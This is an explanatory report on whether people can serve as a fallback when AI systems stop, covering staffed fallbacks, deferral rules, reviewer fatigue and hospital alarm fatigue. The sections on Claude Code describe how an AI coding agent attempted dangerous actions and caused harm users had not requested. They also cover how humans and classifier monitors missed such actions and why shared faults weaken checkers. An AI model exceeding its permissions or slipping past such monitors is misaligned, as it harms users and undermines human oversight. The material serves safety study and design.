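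Sceptics disagree more about what role people should have. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor W. Nicholson Price thinks oversight of medical AI relies too much on individual clinicians. The law article *Humans in the Loop* (2023) proposes keeping people involved but having regulators treat the person and the machine as a single system.

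One objection to all of them is that in some fields people take over successfully. Elish acknowledges that flying has become much safer as it has become more automated, and pilots are still the fallback. Flight 447 is famous because the handover failed. Airbus already knew that ice could block those sensors and had begun to replace them, so other crews had presumably met the same fault and landed safely. Accident reports can show how handovers fail, but they are poor evidence of how often, because hardly anyone writes about the ones that go well.

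Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not rushed. A reviewer who can spend six minutes on a message and phone a colleague about it is in a much better position than the pilots of Flight 447 were, but that advantage shrinks as the queue grows.

Sceptics can answer that aviation supports their case, because the law requires airline pilots to stay in practice. The EU AI Act requires overseers to be competent but, as Gan and Gan point out, does not specify how they should stay competent while an AI does the routine work.

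Much of this disagreement is about facts that an organization could find out. The most important is how well its people do the work unaided after months of working with the AI, since studies of colonoscopy and flying have found that people perform worse unaided after working with automation. The organization would also need to know how long each decision can wait and how soon trained help could arrive. The manager of the message service could start by asking when each of the ten reviewers last answered a routine message without the AI, and then check whether those messages were answered correctly.

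## The case for requiring a staffed and tested fallback

Some people accept most of the sceptics' case against human fallback but still think it can work. They see it as something an organization can build, pay for and measure, like a backup generator, and they would require the organization to show that it works before anyone relies on it. Shelby counts human oversight as protection against an AI failure only if the manual route has staff, those staff can still work without the AI, and they use the route often enough to keep it viable. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" if the organization has closed its manual process or let it deteriorate.

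This argument is about what organizations should do. Shelby illustrates it with simplified examples, which can't show that firms following the advice cope better when their AI stops.

### Which systems need a fallback

Shelby proposes that a firm first list every AI component behind each important service, including any inside purchased products. The firm then judges how much the service would suffer without each component and what could replace it. A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort. It is degradable if a reduced or non-AI process could keep the service within its impact tolerance. If neither is possible, the component is irreducible, and its failure causes the service to fail.

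| Tier | Importance to the service | If the component is lost | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Nothing can replace it | Tell the board, plan how to leave the supplier, and work to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High | Another model or a reduced process takes over | Set a tolerance for running without it and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | Nothing can replace it | Contain it and watch for its spread into critical services |
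| 4 | Low | Another model takes over | Monitor it as usual |

In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If the firm scraps the old rules and has no other way to monitor payments, the model belongs in Tier 1, however accurate it is. Keeping the rules up to date would give the firm a fallback.

A component can change tier without anyone deciding that it should. The customer-service assistant in Shelby's financial firm stays in Tier 2 only while the contact centre can absorb its work, so each cut to the centre's staff moves the assistant closer to Tier 1. The imaginary message service might record its AI as Tier 2, with the ten reviewers as its fallback, but the AI is really in Tier 1 because ten reviewers cannot absorb 1,200 messages an hour.

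### What the plan has to settle

Hospitals already have detailed guidance on working without computers. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), one of the SAFER self-assessment guides from the US government's health IT office, deals with the loss of electronic health records, but much of it would apply to an AI system. ONC recommends a written policy that states when to declare a downtime, who takes charge on the clinical and technical sides, and how everyone will be notified. Staff should keep a paper copy of the policy on each unit, and the downtime alert should not travel over the network that has failed.

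A policy for AI also needs triggers that people can observe. The message service might halt its AI if the AI's score on test messages with known answers drops below a set level, if a patient comes to harm after an AI reply, or if a reviewer sees several strange replies in a row and can't explain them. To catch silent degradation, Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before they treat it as failed. Shelby acknowledges that this monitoring is much harder when an outside supplier runs the model and can change it without notice.

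The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not pass, set a precise trigger for halting a companion chatbot. As Perez describes it, a second credible sign of crisis from a user within 72 hours would have stopped the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. An operator would still have needed enough moderators to keep distressed users from waiting without a reply.

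Someone close to the work should be able to halt the system without first finding an engineer. At the message service, any reviewer could do this, and a senior nurse could decide how long the halt lasts. Perez adds that the system must check that a stop command is genuine, because an impostor could otherwise shut the service down. Writing down each person's role also helps, and Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who monitors an AI system, who decides and who intervenes. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found that two people shared the oversight role and that each might leave it to the other.

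Time to safe manual control is the interval from the halt until people are running the service steadily, within stated limits, without the AI. It includes noticing the halt, gathering staff, opening the right tools and working out what the AI left unfinished. If that takes the message service half an hour, 600 messages will be waiting when staff start answering.

Lost skill can lengthen that interval. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cyber-security agency CISA and eight partner agencies, covers the systems that run physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can lose the skills to run equipment safely by hand, and lists educating staff about AI as the remedy in its table of risks. SecureWorld's *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach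 for AI in OT*, a trade-press summary, highlights the call for manual override mechanisms, but operators who take control through an override also need to know how to run the plant.

The plan must also specify how much of the service people will keep running. Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum level of service while their AI is down, enough to triage patients, authorize payments or keep water flowing. Rules for each sector would set that level. Perez finds no such duty in existing law on AI or business continuity. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, comes close, as it would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring AI developers to be able to move operations that depend on their systems to a backup or an earlier version.

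The plan depends heavily on how long the minimum must last. ONC recommends that each care area keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours. After many ransomware attacks on hospitals, John Riggi of the American Hospital Association called for procedures that could sustain clinical care for up to four weeks. A team that can manage one long shift may be unable to keep going for four weeks.

Finally, someone has to decide when to switch the AI back on. Perez found that no current AI law specifies who may authorize this or on what evidence. The message service could require engineers to fix the fault and retest the AI, then run it in the background so that reviewers can compare its answers with their own. The service would also need a record of every reply people had sent, or the AI might answer the same patients again and contradict the earlier replies. ONC gives similar advice about the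 links between hospital computer systems, where a careless restart can silently lose data in transit.

### How a supervisor can check it

British financial regulators have made much of this an enforceable standard. *Operational resilience* sets out what the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, expects of banks and insurers. Each firm draws up a fairly short list of services whose disruption could endanger the firm, its insurance policyholders or, in some cases, the financial system. It then sets an impact tolerance for each service, which is the point where any further disruption would create that danger.

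Every tolerance must include a length of time, which a firm can combine with a volume. For example, it might set a limit of one day for running a service below a certain percentage of normal capacity. The firm must assume that the disruption will occur when it sets the limit, so it can't argue that a failure is too unlikely to matter. The limit applies at peak times and on quiet days, and the firm must be able to stay within it in "severe but plausible" scenarios, even if the part that failed belongs to a supplier. A firm that finds it can't must produce a plan and a timetable for fixing the problem.

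A supervisor can therefore compare the firm's declared limit with its test results, and later check whether the firm met its own deadline. A general promise that staff will take over would be much harder to check.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, such as when a firm can't trust its data. It does not want an impact tolerance to force firms into inappropriate actions during a disruption. This matters for AI because a limit that penalized every minute offline would discourage people from stopping a system they had good reason to doubt.

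A health system would have to adapt these rules, because the authority's main concern is whether the firm stays sound, while a hospital's limit should depend on harm to patients. Shelby would also extend the tolerance to cover correctness, so that a service could breach it by giving prompt but wrong answers.

### Finding the urgent messages

Suppose the message service decides that it must at least answer urgent messages, those that need a reply within the hour. If 6% of messages are urgent, 72 arrive each hour. The ten reviewers can answer 100 an hour, so the plan seems to work.

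But reviewers no longer have the AI to find the urgent messages. If they open messages in order of arrival, the 100 they answer will include only about six urgent ones, and the other 66 will stay in the queue. Even at 30 seconds each, skimming all 1,200 messages first would take ten hours of work, so ten reviewers would spend the whole hour reading and answer nobody.

The plan fails unless the service can sort messages without the AI, for example by using patients' own urgent flags and a fixed list of words. Suppose these rules select 200 messages an hour, including 65 of the 72 urgent ones. Reviewers skim all 200 and answer the 65, which takes

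200 × 0.5 + 65 × 6 = 490 minutes.

Ten reviewers have 600 minutes between them each hour, which is enough at six minutes per answer. But if the AI also writes the case summaries, losing those summaries raises the time per answer to nine minutes. The service also has to cope with its busiest hour, when 50% more messages might arrive.

| Conditions | Work arriving in an hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
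| Ordinary hour, with summaries | 490 minutes | 9 |
| Ordinary hour, no summaries | 685 minutes | 12 |
| Busiest hour, no summaries | 1,028 minutes | 18 |

The rules still miss seven urgent messages in an ordinary hour. The patients who sent them depend on the phone number in the automatic notice, and the service would need more staff to take their calls.

### A claim that a test could refute

With these figures, the message service could replace "reviewers will take over" with something like this:

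> Whenever the AI stops, even in the busiest hour of the week, eighteen trained reviewers will be working without it within 15 minutes. For the next eight hours, they will answer at least 85% of urgent messages within an hour of arrival. Fewer than 2% of their answers will contain an error that could seriously harm a patient. Everyone who writes will receive a notice within five minutes that replies may be late, with a number to call about urgent symptoms. The AI will restart only after it passes its standard tests and the clinical lead agrees.

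The target is 85% because the sorting rules find only about 90% of urgent messages and some replies will be late. A stricter health system might reject that figure, but it would know what level of performance it was rejecting. Each sentence of the claim can also be tested separately. If the reviewers took 40 minutes to start, the claim would be false even if every answer they gave was perfect.

The test has to be long enough to distinguish a good team from a lucky one. A team that made serious errors in 2% of its answers would have about a 5% chance of getting through 150 answers without one. A clean run of 150 is therefore fairly good evidence that the team's serious error rate is below 2%, and at 65 answers an hour the test would take a little over two hours. A clean run of ten would show very little, because even a team with a 20% error rate would manage that about one time in nine.

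A test result also applies only to the conditions tested. If half the reviewers leave or the number of messages doubles, the service has to test its fallback again. It has to retest even if nothing else changes, because people get out of practice.

### The cost of people on standby

One objection is that the fallback requires eighteen reviewers, while the deferred cases keep only six busy on an ordinary day. If the service runs around the clock, it needs eighteen on every shift. A manager whose AI rarely fails will find that hard to justify.

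Supporters can reply that a minimum service costs much less than a full one. Without summaries, answering every message in the busiest hour would take 270 people. The extra reviewers can also do other work until they are needed. Nurses who normally make routine follow-up calls could set those calls aside for a day and join the reviewers within 15 minutes, if they have practised and no other emergency plan counts on the same nurses. For systems that can't have a human fallback, Shelby recommends planning how to leave the supplier and making the model easier to replace.

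This doesn't help a clinic that can barely answer its messages now. If the clinic had to staff a fallback before using AI, it might not use AI, and its patients would wait longer every day so that they would be safer during a rare halt. Perez's proposal to set the minimum sector by sector allows a lower standard in such places, although it doesn't specify how low.

### Testing without hurting patients

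Turning off a working AI to test the fallback staff puts patients at risk. By the figures above, a two-hour test in ordinary conditions would leave 14 urgent messages unsorted. If this harmed a patient, the organization would struggle to explain why it had turned off a working system.

The service can test most of the claim without switching anything off. It can run the sorting rules on last month's messages, whose urgency it already knows. It can also give reviewers copies of live messages to answer while the AI handles the originals. It would need extra staff that day, because the usual deferred cases would still arrive.

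A live exercise is still the only way to find out whether people notice the halt, turn up and get started in time. The service could hold it at a quiet hour and keep the AI running where the reviewers can't see it, with a supervisor who steps in when the rules miss an urgent message. This protects patients, but because the AI stays on, the exercise wouldn't show whether the sorting rules run on the same server and would fail with it. Planned maintenance would be a good time to check.

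### When paperwork passes for proof

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, already requires them to have continuity and disaster recovery plans, but a hospital can have both without being able to carry them out. ONC's guide has a similar weakness because organizations rate themselves. A hospital could honestly give its paper forms the top rating, which means following at least 91% of the guidance on a point, without ever timing anyone who used them. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight arrangements can create an illusion of control, and that regulators will have difficulty defining and testing compliance.

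Outside inspection is one answer. The Joint Commission's *Cyber Resilience Readiness Certification Review Process Guide* (2026) describes a certification for hospitals preparing for cyberattacks. A reviewer picks about five areas, asks staff to walk through the manual process for particular patients, and checks whether extra people would be available. In radiology, the suggested questions include how staff would rank scan requests by urgency and postpone the less urgent ones, which is the problem the message service faces. The reviewer also asks what went wrong in past exercises and how the hospital tested the changes it made afterwards. A reviewer could ask the same questions about an AI halt, although the guide isn't about AI.

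A nurse who can explain a paper process to a visiting inspector might still fall behind when using it on a full ward. The Joint Commission asks hospitals to limit how many staff take part in inspection walk-throughs, to avoid distracting them from patients, so the visit is a weak test of capacity. An inspector could test capacity by choosing the date of a live exercise, watching whoever is on shift, and seeing all the results, including the failures.

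Managers will be tempted to arrange easy tests if a bad result means losing the AI. They have less reason to hide a problem under the Prudential Regulation Authority's approach, which requires a firm that falls short to fix the problem on a timetable. But the AI then keeps running with a fallback that has already failed a test. Until new staff arrive, the quickest way to reduce that risk may be to cut how much work people would have to take over in a halt.

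## The case for sending less work to people

Some people would reduce the overload by having safeguards send less work to humans. They treat human attention as scarce and want to use it only where a person is likely to change the outcome. They would defer fewer cases, choose those cases better, and let another machine take over where it can.

### Approving without reading

Some of the best recent evidence for this view comes from AI coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked its user for permission before running most commands. Each request is a small case deferral, since the agent waits for a person to decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

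That could mean nearly all the commands are harmless. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

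The company published these figures about its own product to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, and someone guarding a real database might read more carefully. Even so, anyone who counts human approval as a safeguard presumably expects it to stop more than one dangerous command in seven.

Frequent permission requests also encourage people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or turned off its requests about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests disabled.

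Users respond differently to Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, rejecting 39% of them. This suggests that they read the plans. It doesn't show that they catch more risks this way, because many of the rejected plans were probably unwelcome rather than dangerous. Answering one question about a plan also takes less time than answering fifty about commands.

### When to ask a person

The simplest deferral rule passes a case to a person whenever the AI's confidence falls below a fixed level. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) explains that critics objected to this rule because it ignores how well the person would do. These critics instead proposed learning to defer, which estimates how likely the AI and the person each are to be right.

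Suppose the AI is right with probability m and the person with probability h. If a wrong answer costs c and a review costs r, the rule defers when

c × (h − m) > r.

At the imaginary message service, a review takes six minutes. If a wrong reply does as much damage as wasting 100 minutes of a reviewer's time, the service should send a message to a reviewer when the reviewer's chance of answering correctly is more than six percentage points higher than the AI's. If the AI has an 80% chance and a reviewer has a 95% chance, the message goes to the reviewer. If the chances are 60% and 62%, the AI keeps the message, even though it is less likely to be right than in the first case, because a reviewer would hardly do better.

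This basic rule treats reviewers as always available and equally accurate all day. Later methods have dropped those assumptions.

### Reviewers who are busy

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, added a queue. They were writing about social media, where Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023. A fixed threshold can swamp the reviewers when few are working and waste their time when many are. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, a post of type k goes to a reviewer when

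β × r_k × ℓ_k ≥ Q_k.

Here r_k is the expected loss in each period if the AI decides alone, ℓ_k is the number of periods people would view the post for, and Q_k is the number of similar posts already waiting. The weight β sets how much a loss counts relative to a delay. As the queue grows, a post has to be riskier to be added to it.

In a simulation of 500,000 periods, the number of reviewers dropped from nine to two for a fifth of the time. The rule did almost as well as an idealized benchmark with the same limited staff. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the number of reviewers on duty. The simulation assumed that reviewers never make mistakes.

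Alves and colleagues gave each expert a separate workload limit. Their method assigns each case in a batch, such as a day's work, to the AI or to a particular person. It looks for the set of assignments with the lowest expected loss from errors that keeps everyone within their limit. Managers can change the limits from day to day without retraining the AI.

The test used a public set of one million synthetic bank-account applications, modelled on real applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts, each with different weaknesses, reviewed the suspicious ones. The method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, although in one of six scenarios it did no better than assigning cases at random. The AI was assigned only about a tenth of the cases, so the improvement came from matching cases to people rather than from sending people less work.

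Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, an October paper, applied the idea of a congested queue to language models. Their rule defers an answer when

c × (1 − h_j) > M.

In this formula, h_j is the share of the AI's answers that are correct at confidence level j, and c is again the cost of a wrong answer. M is the cost of a review plus the cost of the extra waiting that one more case causes, so it rises as the queue grows. In the main tests, a wrong answer cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each question in the queue cost 0.03 per round. The expert had a 35% chance of finishing a question in any round. With those values, the best rule never defers an answer with more than about a 69% chance of being right, even when the expert is idle.

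The system has to learn how far to trust the AI's confidence, but only an expert's review shows whether an answer was right. Saketos and colleagues therefore start by assuming the AI is unreliable and relax that assumption as reviews come in. They tested this method on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, using small Qwen language models. They measured confidence by having the model answer each question 20 times and counting how often its answers matched.

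Agreement was nearly useless as a guide to correctness on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. A rule that treated agreement as a reliable sign of correctness led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the proposed method. The same rule was competitive on the mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative. The experts in these tests were always right.

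### Reviewers who get tired

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* drops the assumption that reviewers stay equally accurate. Its method, FALCON, counts how many cases a person has handled in a session. The simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy after n cases = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₀))).

The decline runs from the peak towards the base level, where n₀ is its midpoint and k is its steepness. FALCON learns by trial and error to get as many decisions right as possible while keeping the human share of the work within set limits. It might send a hard case to a fresh reviewer but leave a similar case with the AI late in the session.

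The tests used four collections of images, showing everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone and scenes that evoke emotions. Each method's score was its accuracy averaged over every division of the work, from all-human to all-AI. FALCON beat the best competing method by about one to three percentage points. On the everyday objects, its lead was 0.8 points when the simulated people hardly tired and the methods had trained on that pattern, but five points when the people tired quickly.

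Another test used a published curve for radiologists, whose rate of correctly recalling patients fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again did best, but the test applied the curve to a simulated reviewer of colon tissue images. The method also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that reviewers don't recover during a session.

People may also be busy with something else. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a submarine sailor who tracks nearby vessels while monitoring a cyber-security display. They propose estimating the sailor's workload from the submarine's own data, such as its depth, the number of vessels nearby and how often it has manoeuvred in the past hour. The system would hold back low-value alerts when the sailor is busy, but show more of them when the submarine's communications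 left it exposed to attack. Nobody has tested whether those data predict how well the sailor reviews alerts.

### When more review makes a system less safe

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that if every request tires the reviewer, then beyond some point sending more actions for review lets more dangerous ones through.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files, and deliberately chose many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. The system then allowed every action below a chosen score and sent the others to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability after ℓ reviews was

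r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of actions they can review before they start to tire. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Their reliability falls to 60% by the 45th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action could get through if the system allowed it or a tired reviewer approved it. Turan varied the cut-off score to find what share of actions should go to review so that the fewest dangerous ones got through.

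| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption and that the reviewers were simulated, and presents the result as a reason to study real people. The simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't confirm it, because a reviewer who is assumed to get steadily worse will eventually do more harm than good on low-risk actions.

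The range of 64% to 72% also depends heavily on the mix of actions. By Turan's labels, two-thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking. A real agent's actions are mostly routine, so the safest share to review could be far lower. The labels are also debatable. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

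Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect, which seems unrealistic given that Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in six even early in a session. If real users are similar, sending them fewer requests would prevent some of the decline but wouldn't make them careful reviewers.

### Letting another machine take over

An automated fallback can spare people many of these decisions. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers flagged a harmless request, the weaker Opus 4.8 still answered it, so the user didn't have to wait for a reviewer.

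Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier in place of the human approver. Anthropic introduced it on March 24, 2026, and made it available to all users on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Some actions, such as reading files, go ahead without a check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check for riskier ones. A fast filter, which errs towards blocking, screens each of these, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter flags.

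On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, or about 850. Adding the second check reduced that to 0.4%, or about 40. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The system calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and if nobody is available, it ends the process.

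The second check also lets more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, while the filter alone missed 6.6%. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

Most users may not be that careful. Anthropic later reviewed sessions its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

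### Trusting the system under suspicion

When a deferral rule keeps a case away from people, somebody has decided to trust a machine with it. That is reasonable while the machine works as it did when the rule was set up, but safeguards exist partly for when it stops working that way.

Rules that defer less as the queue grows can make this worse. Suppose a fault makes the message service's AI unsure about 300 messages an hour instead of 60. The ten reviewers can answer only 100, so the queue grows and the rule sends them fewer messages. Soon the AI is answering about 200 doubtful messages an hour that it would have passed to a person on a normal day. Lykouris and Weng allow the number of posts to change over time but assume that the mix of harmful and harmless posts within each type stays the same. Saketos and colleagues assume that the AI's accuracy at each confidence level is constant. A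 rule based on either assumption would respond to a fault as if it were an unusually busy day.

The service could treat a sudden jump in doubtful cases as a reason to stop the AI, as well as a reason to defer fewer of them to people. That would catch a fault that lowers the AI's confidence, but not one that leaves it confidently wrong. To find the second kind, people have to check some of the AI's confident answers.

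Several of these methods include such checks. Lykouris and Weng reserve one place in the queue for a post whose review would help the AI learn to classify similar ones. Conklin and colleagues admit that their design could teach sailors to approve alerts without thinking. They would log every alert the system hides and regularly require people to review a sample.

Reviewers who check only a sample of replies take time to find a fault. If the message service checked a random 1% of the 1,140 replies its AI sends each hour, reviewers would have about 11 more messages to read each hour, which they could fit in. Suppose a fault made 10% of replies harmful and reviewers recognized every harmful reply they saw. They would have about a 69% chance of finding one in the first hour and about a 90% chance within two. In those two hours, roughly 230 patients would have received a harmful reply.

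### Faults in common

The fallback model may have the same faults as the model it replaces. In the version of auto mode that Anthropic described in detail, the classifier was a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous action is safe, but this doesn't help if both models misunderstand an instruction in the same way. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes, which doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history.

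A checker that shares faults with the agent it checks can miss more dangerous actions than its average error rate suggests. Suppose a checker normally misses 10% of dangerous actions. If its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it lets through 100 out of 1,000. But if 200 of the 1,000 result from a misunderstanding that both models share, it could miss all 200, plus 80 of the other 800, for a total of 280. An organization that measured the checker only on ordinary mistakes would still expect 100 misses.

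When no reviewer is free, a service might also let its main AI answer cases that it would normally defer. Alves and colleagues warn against relying on this if developers trained the AI and its deferral rule together. Joint training lets the AI's accuracy stay low on cases it would defer, so it is weakest on the cases it would have to answer without reviewers. They therefore train the two parts separately, though this may reduce accuracy somewhat in normal operation.

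### When the whole system stops

A better deferral rule does not reduce people's work during a system stop. Even if the message service had halved its deferrals, all 1,200 messages an hour would still go to the reviewers, and a manager might already have cut the team because it had less to do.

An automated fallback can still help if it runs separately from the system that stopped. Opus 4.8 could stand in for Fable 5 in June because the government's order did not cover it. An order covering all of Anthropic's models, or a failure of the computers they run on, would have removed the fallback too. A health system could reduce that risk by using another supplier's model or a set of fixed rules, if it kept the alternative up to date and tested it.

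The alternative would need to handle about 92% of messages to an acceptable standard to leave the ten reviewers with no more than the 100 an hour they can answer together. If it handled 70%, people would still receive 360 messages an hour, most of them probably difficult, and answering them would take 36 reviewers.

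## Does a high volume of alerts weaken the response?

Sending fewer cases to people makes most sense if frequent alerts weaken their response, as many hospital staff and safety bodies believe they do. The evidence is hard to interpret because the alarms that sound most often also tend to be wrong most often. A nurse who is slow to answer the fortieth alarm of a shift may be tired, or may have noticed that the earlier alarms didn't matter.

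### Why rare faults produce mostly false alerts

Suppose that 1% of the AI's replies at the imaginary message service are unsafe. A safeguard flags 90% of the unsafe replies, which is its sensitivity, and correctly passes 95% of the sound ones, which is its specificity. Out of 10,000 replies, 100 are unsafe and the safeguard flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound replies, or 495. The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is

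90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

So about six flags in seven are false, even though the safeguard is right about 95% of all replies. With prevalence p (the share of replies that are unsafe), sensitivity s and specificity t, the general formula is

positive predictive value = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t)).

| What changes | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Sensitivity rises to 99% | 17% |
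| Specificity rises to 99% | 48% |
| Only 0.1% of replies are unsafe | 1.8% |
| 10% of replies are unsafe | 67% |

The result depends heavily on how many false flags the safeguard raises, and hardly at all on what share of the unsafe replies it catches. If developers made the AI ten times safer but left the safeguard alone (fourth row), reviewers would still get about 509 flags instead of 585, and almost all of them would be false.

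A flag that is right 15% of the time can still be well worth reading. In this example, about one in 940 unflagged replies is unsafe, compared with about one in six or seven flagged replies.

### Millions of alarms

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients in 77 beds. Most were silent messages on a screen, but the audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

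Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Brushing teeth can set off a false alarm. Even among the 168 alarms that correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Newer counts are similar. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) counted almost 13.5 million alarms in a Berlin hospital's intensive care units over about two years, though only one unit had complete logs. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less.

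*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine et al., 2016) found that between 74% and 99% of monitor alarms needed no action. The range is wide partly because researchers define action differently. Klopfenstein and colleagues count an alarm as actionable only if staff treat the patient in response, for example by changing a drug dose or the ventilator settings. An alarm that sends a nurse to check a patient who turns out to be fine would count as non-actionable, although many nurses would be glad to have checked.

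Much of the alarm volume depends on how the hospital sets its monitors. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* compares three configurations. The general surveillance configuration produced 4.2 alarms per 24 hours of monitoring, the critical care configuration produced 83, and the most sensitive produced 320.6. A nurse's total exposure to alarms over a shift ranged from under four minutes to more than five hours.

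### Timing nurses on video

Researchers have written a great deal about alarm fatigue, but few have tested whether more alarms lead to slower responses. Paine and colleagues found only two such studies from the 35 years to April 2015, both small and observational.

In one study, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues followed 710 alarms on an adult ward. Nurses took an average of 57.6 seconds to reach the quarter of patients with the most alarms, 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest, and 42.3 seconds for those in between, so response times did not rise steadily with the number of alarms. The difference between groups only just reached statistical significance, and exposure to false alarms had no detectable effect on response times.

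The other study, by Bonafide and colleagues in 2015, used 210 hours of video from a children's intensive care unit and a children's ward, covering 5,070 alarms. Only 13% of the alarms in intensive care and 1% of those on the ward needed action. Nurses in both places took longer to respond to an alarm as the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours rose. This is probably the most direct evidence that frequent alarms weaken the response. But the alarms weren't randomly assigned, and nurses may have responded more slowly because they were busy with sicker patients when there were many alarms.

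Bonafide's team later filmed 100 children and 38 nurses on one unit in Philadelphia for 551 hours. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports an average response time of seven minutes when the nurse was outside the room. The average was under one minute for alarms that needed action, and nurses responded fastest to potentially lethal heart rhythms.

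The team also found that nurses got a little slower with each hour of the shift, which suggests tiredness. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists physical and mental fatigue among the influences on response. But learning could also explain the slowing, because nurses late in a shift have had hours to find out which patients' monitors keep going off for no reason. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than more experienced nurses, perhaps because they had not yet learned which alarms they could ignore. Nurses with a single patient were also faster, as one would expect if time and distance matter.

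The gap between seven minutes and one minute is encouraging, but if as few alarms needed action on this unit as on the ward in the earlier study, the one-minute figure is based on few events. The gap also doesn't show whether nurses would have been faster with fewer false alarms.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied a Dutch neonatal unit where each infant had a private room and every critical alarm went to the nurse's handheld device. Cameras covered ten infants for 2,369 hours and captured 5,451 critical alarms. For the typical infant, a nurse was already in the room for about a third of the alarms. When no nurse was there, one came in within 90 seconds only 26% of the time.

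That is less worrying given how short many of the alarms were. When no nurse was in the room, half of the low-oxygen alarms ended within ten seconds, before most people could have reached the door. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. They were 47% higher for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and 65% lower for ventilator alarms. In a questionnaire, the unit's nurses described checking the handheld device and considering the infant's history before deciding whether to go. They did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle.

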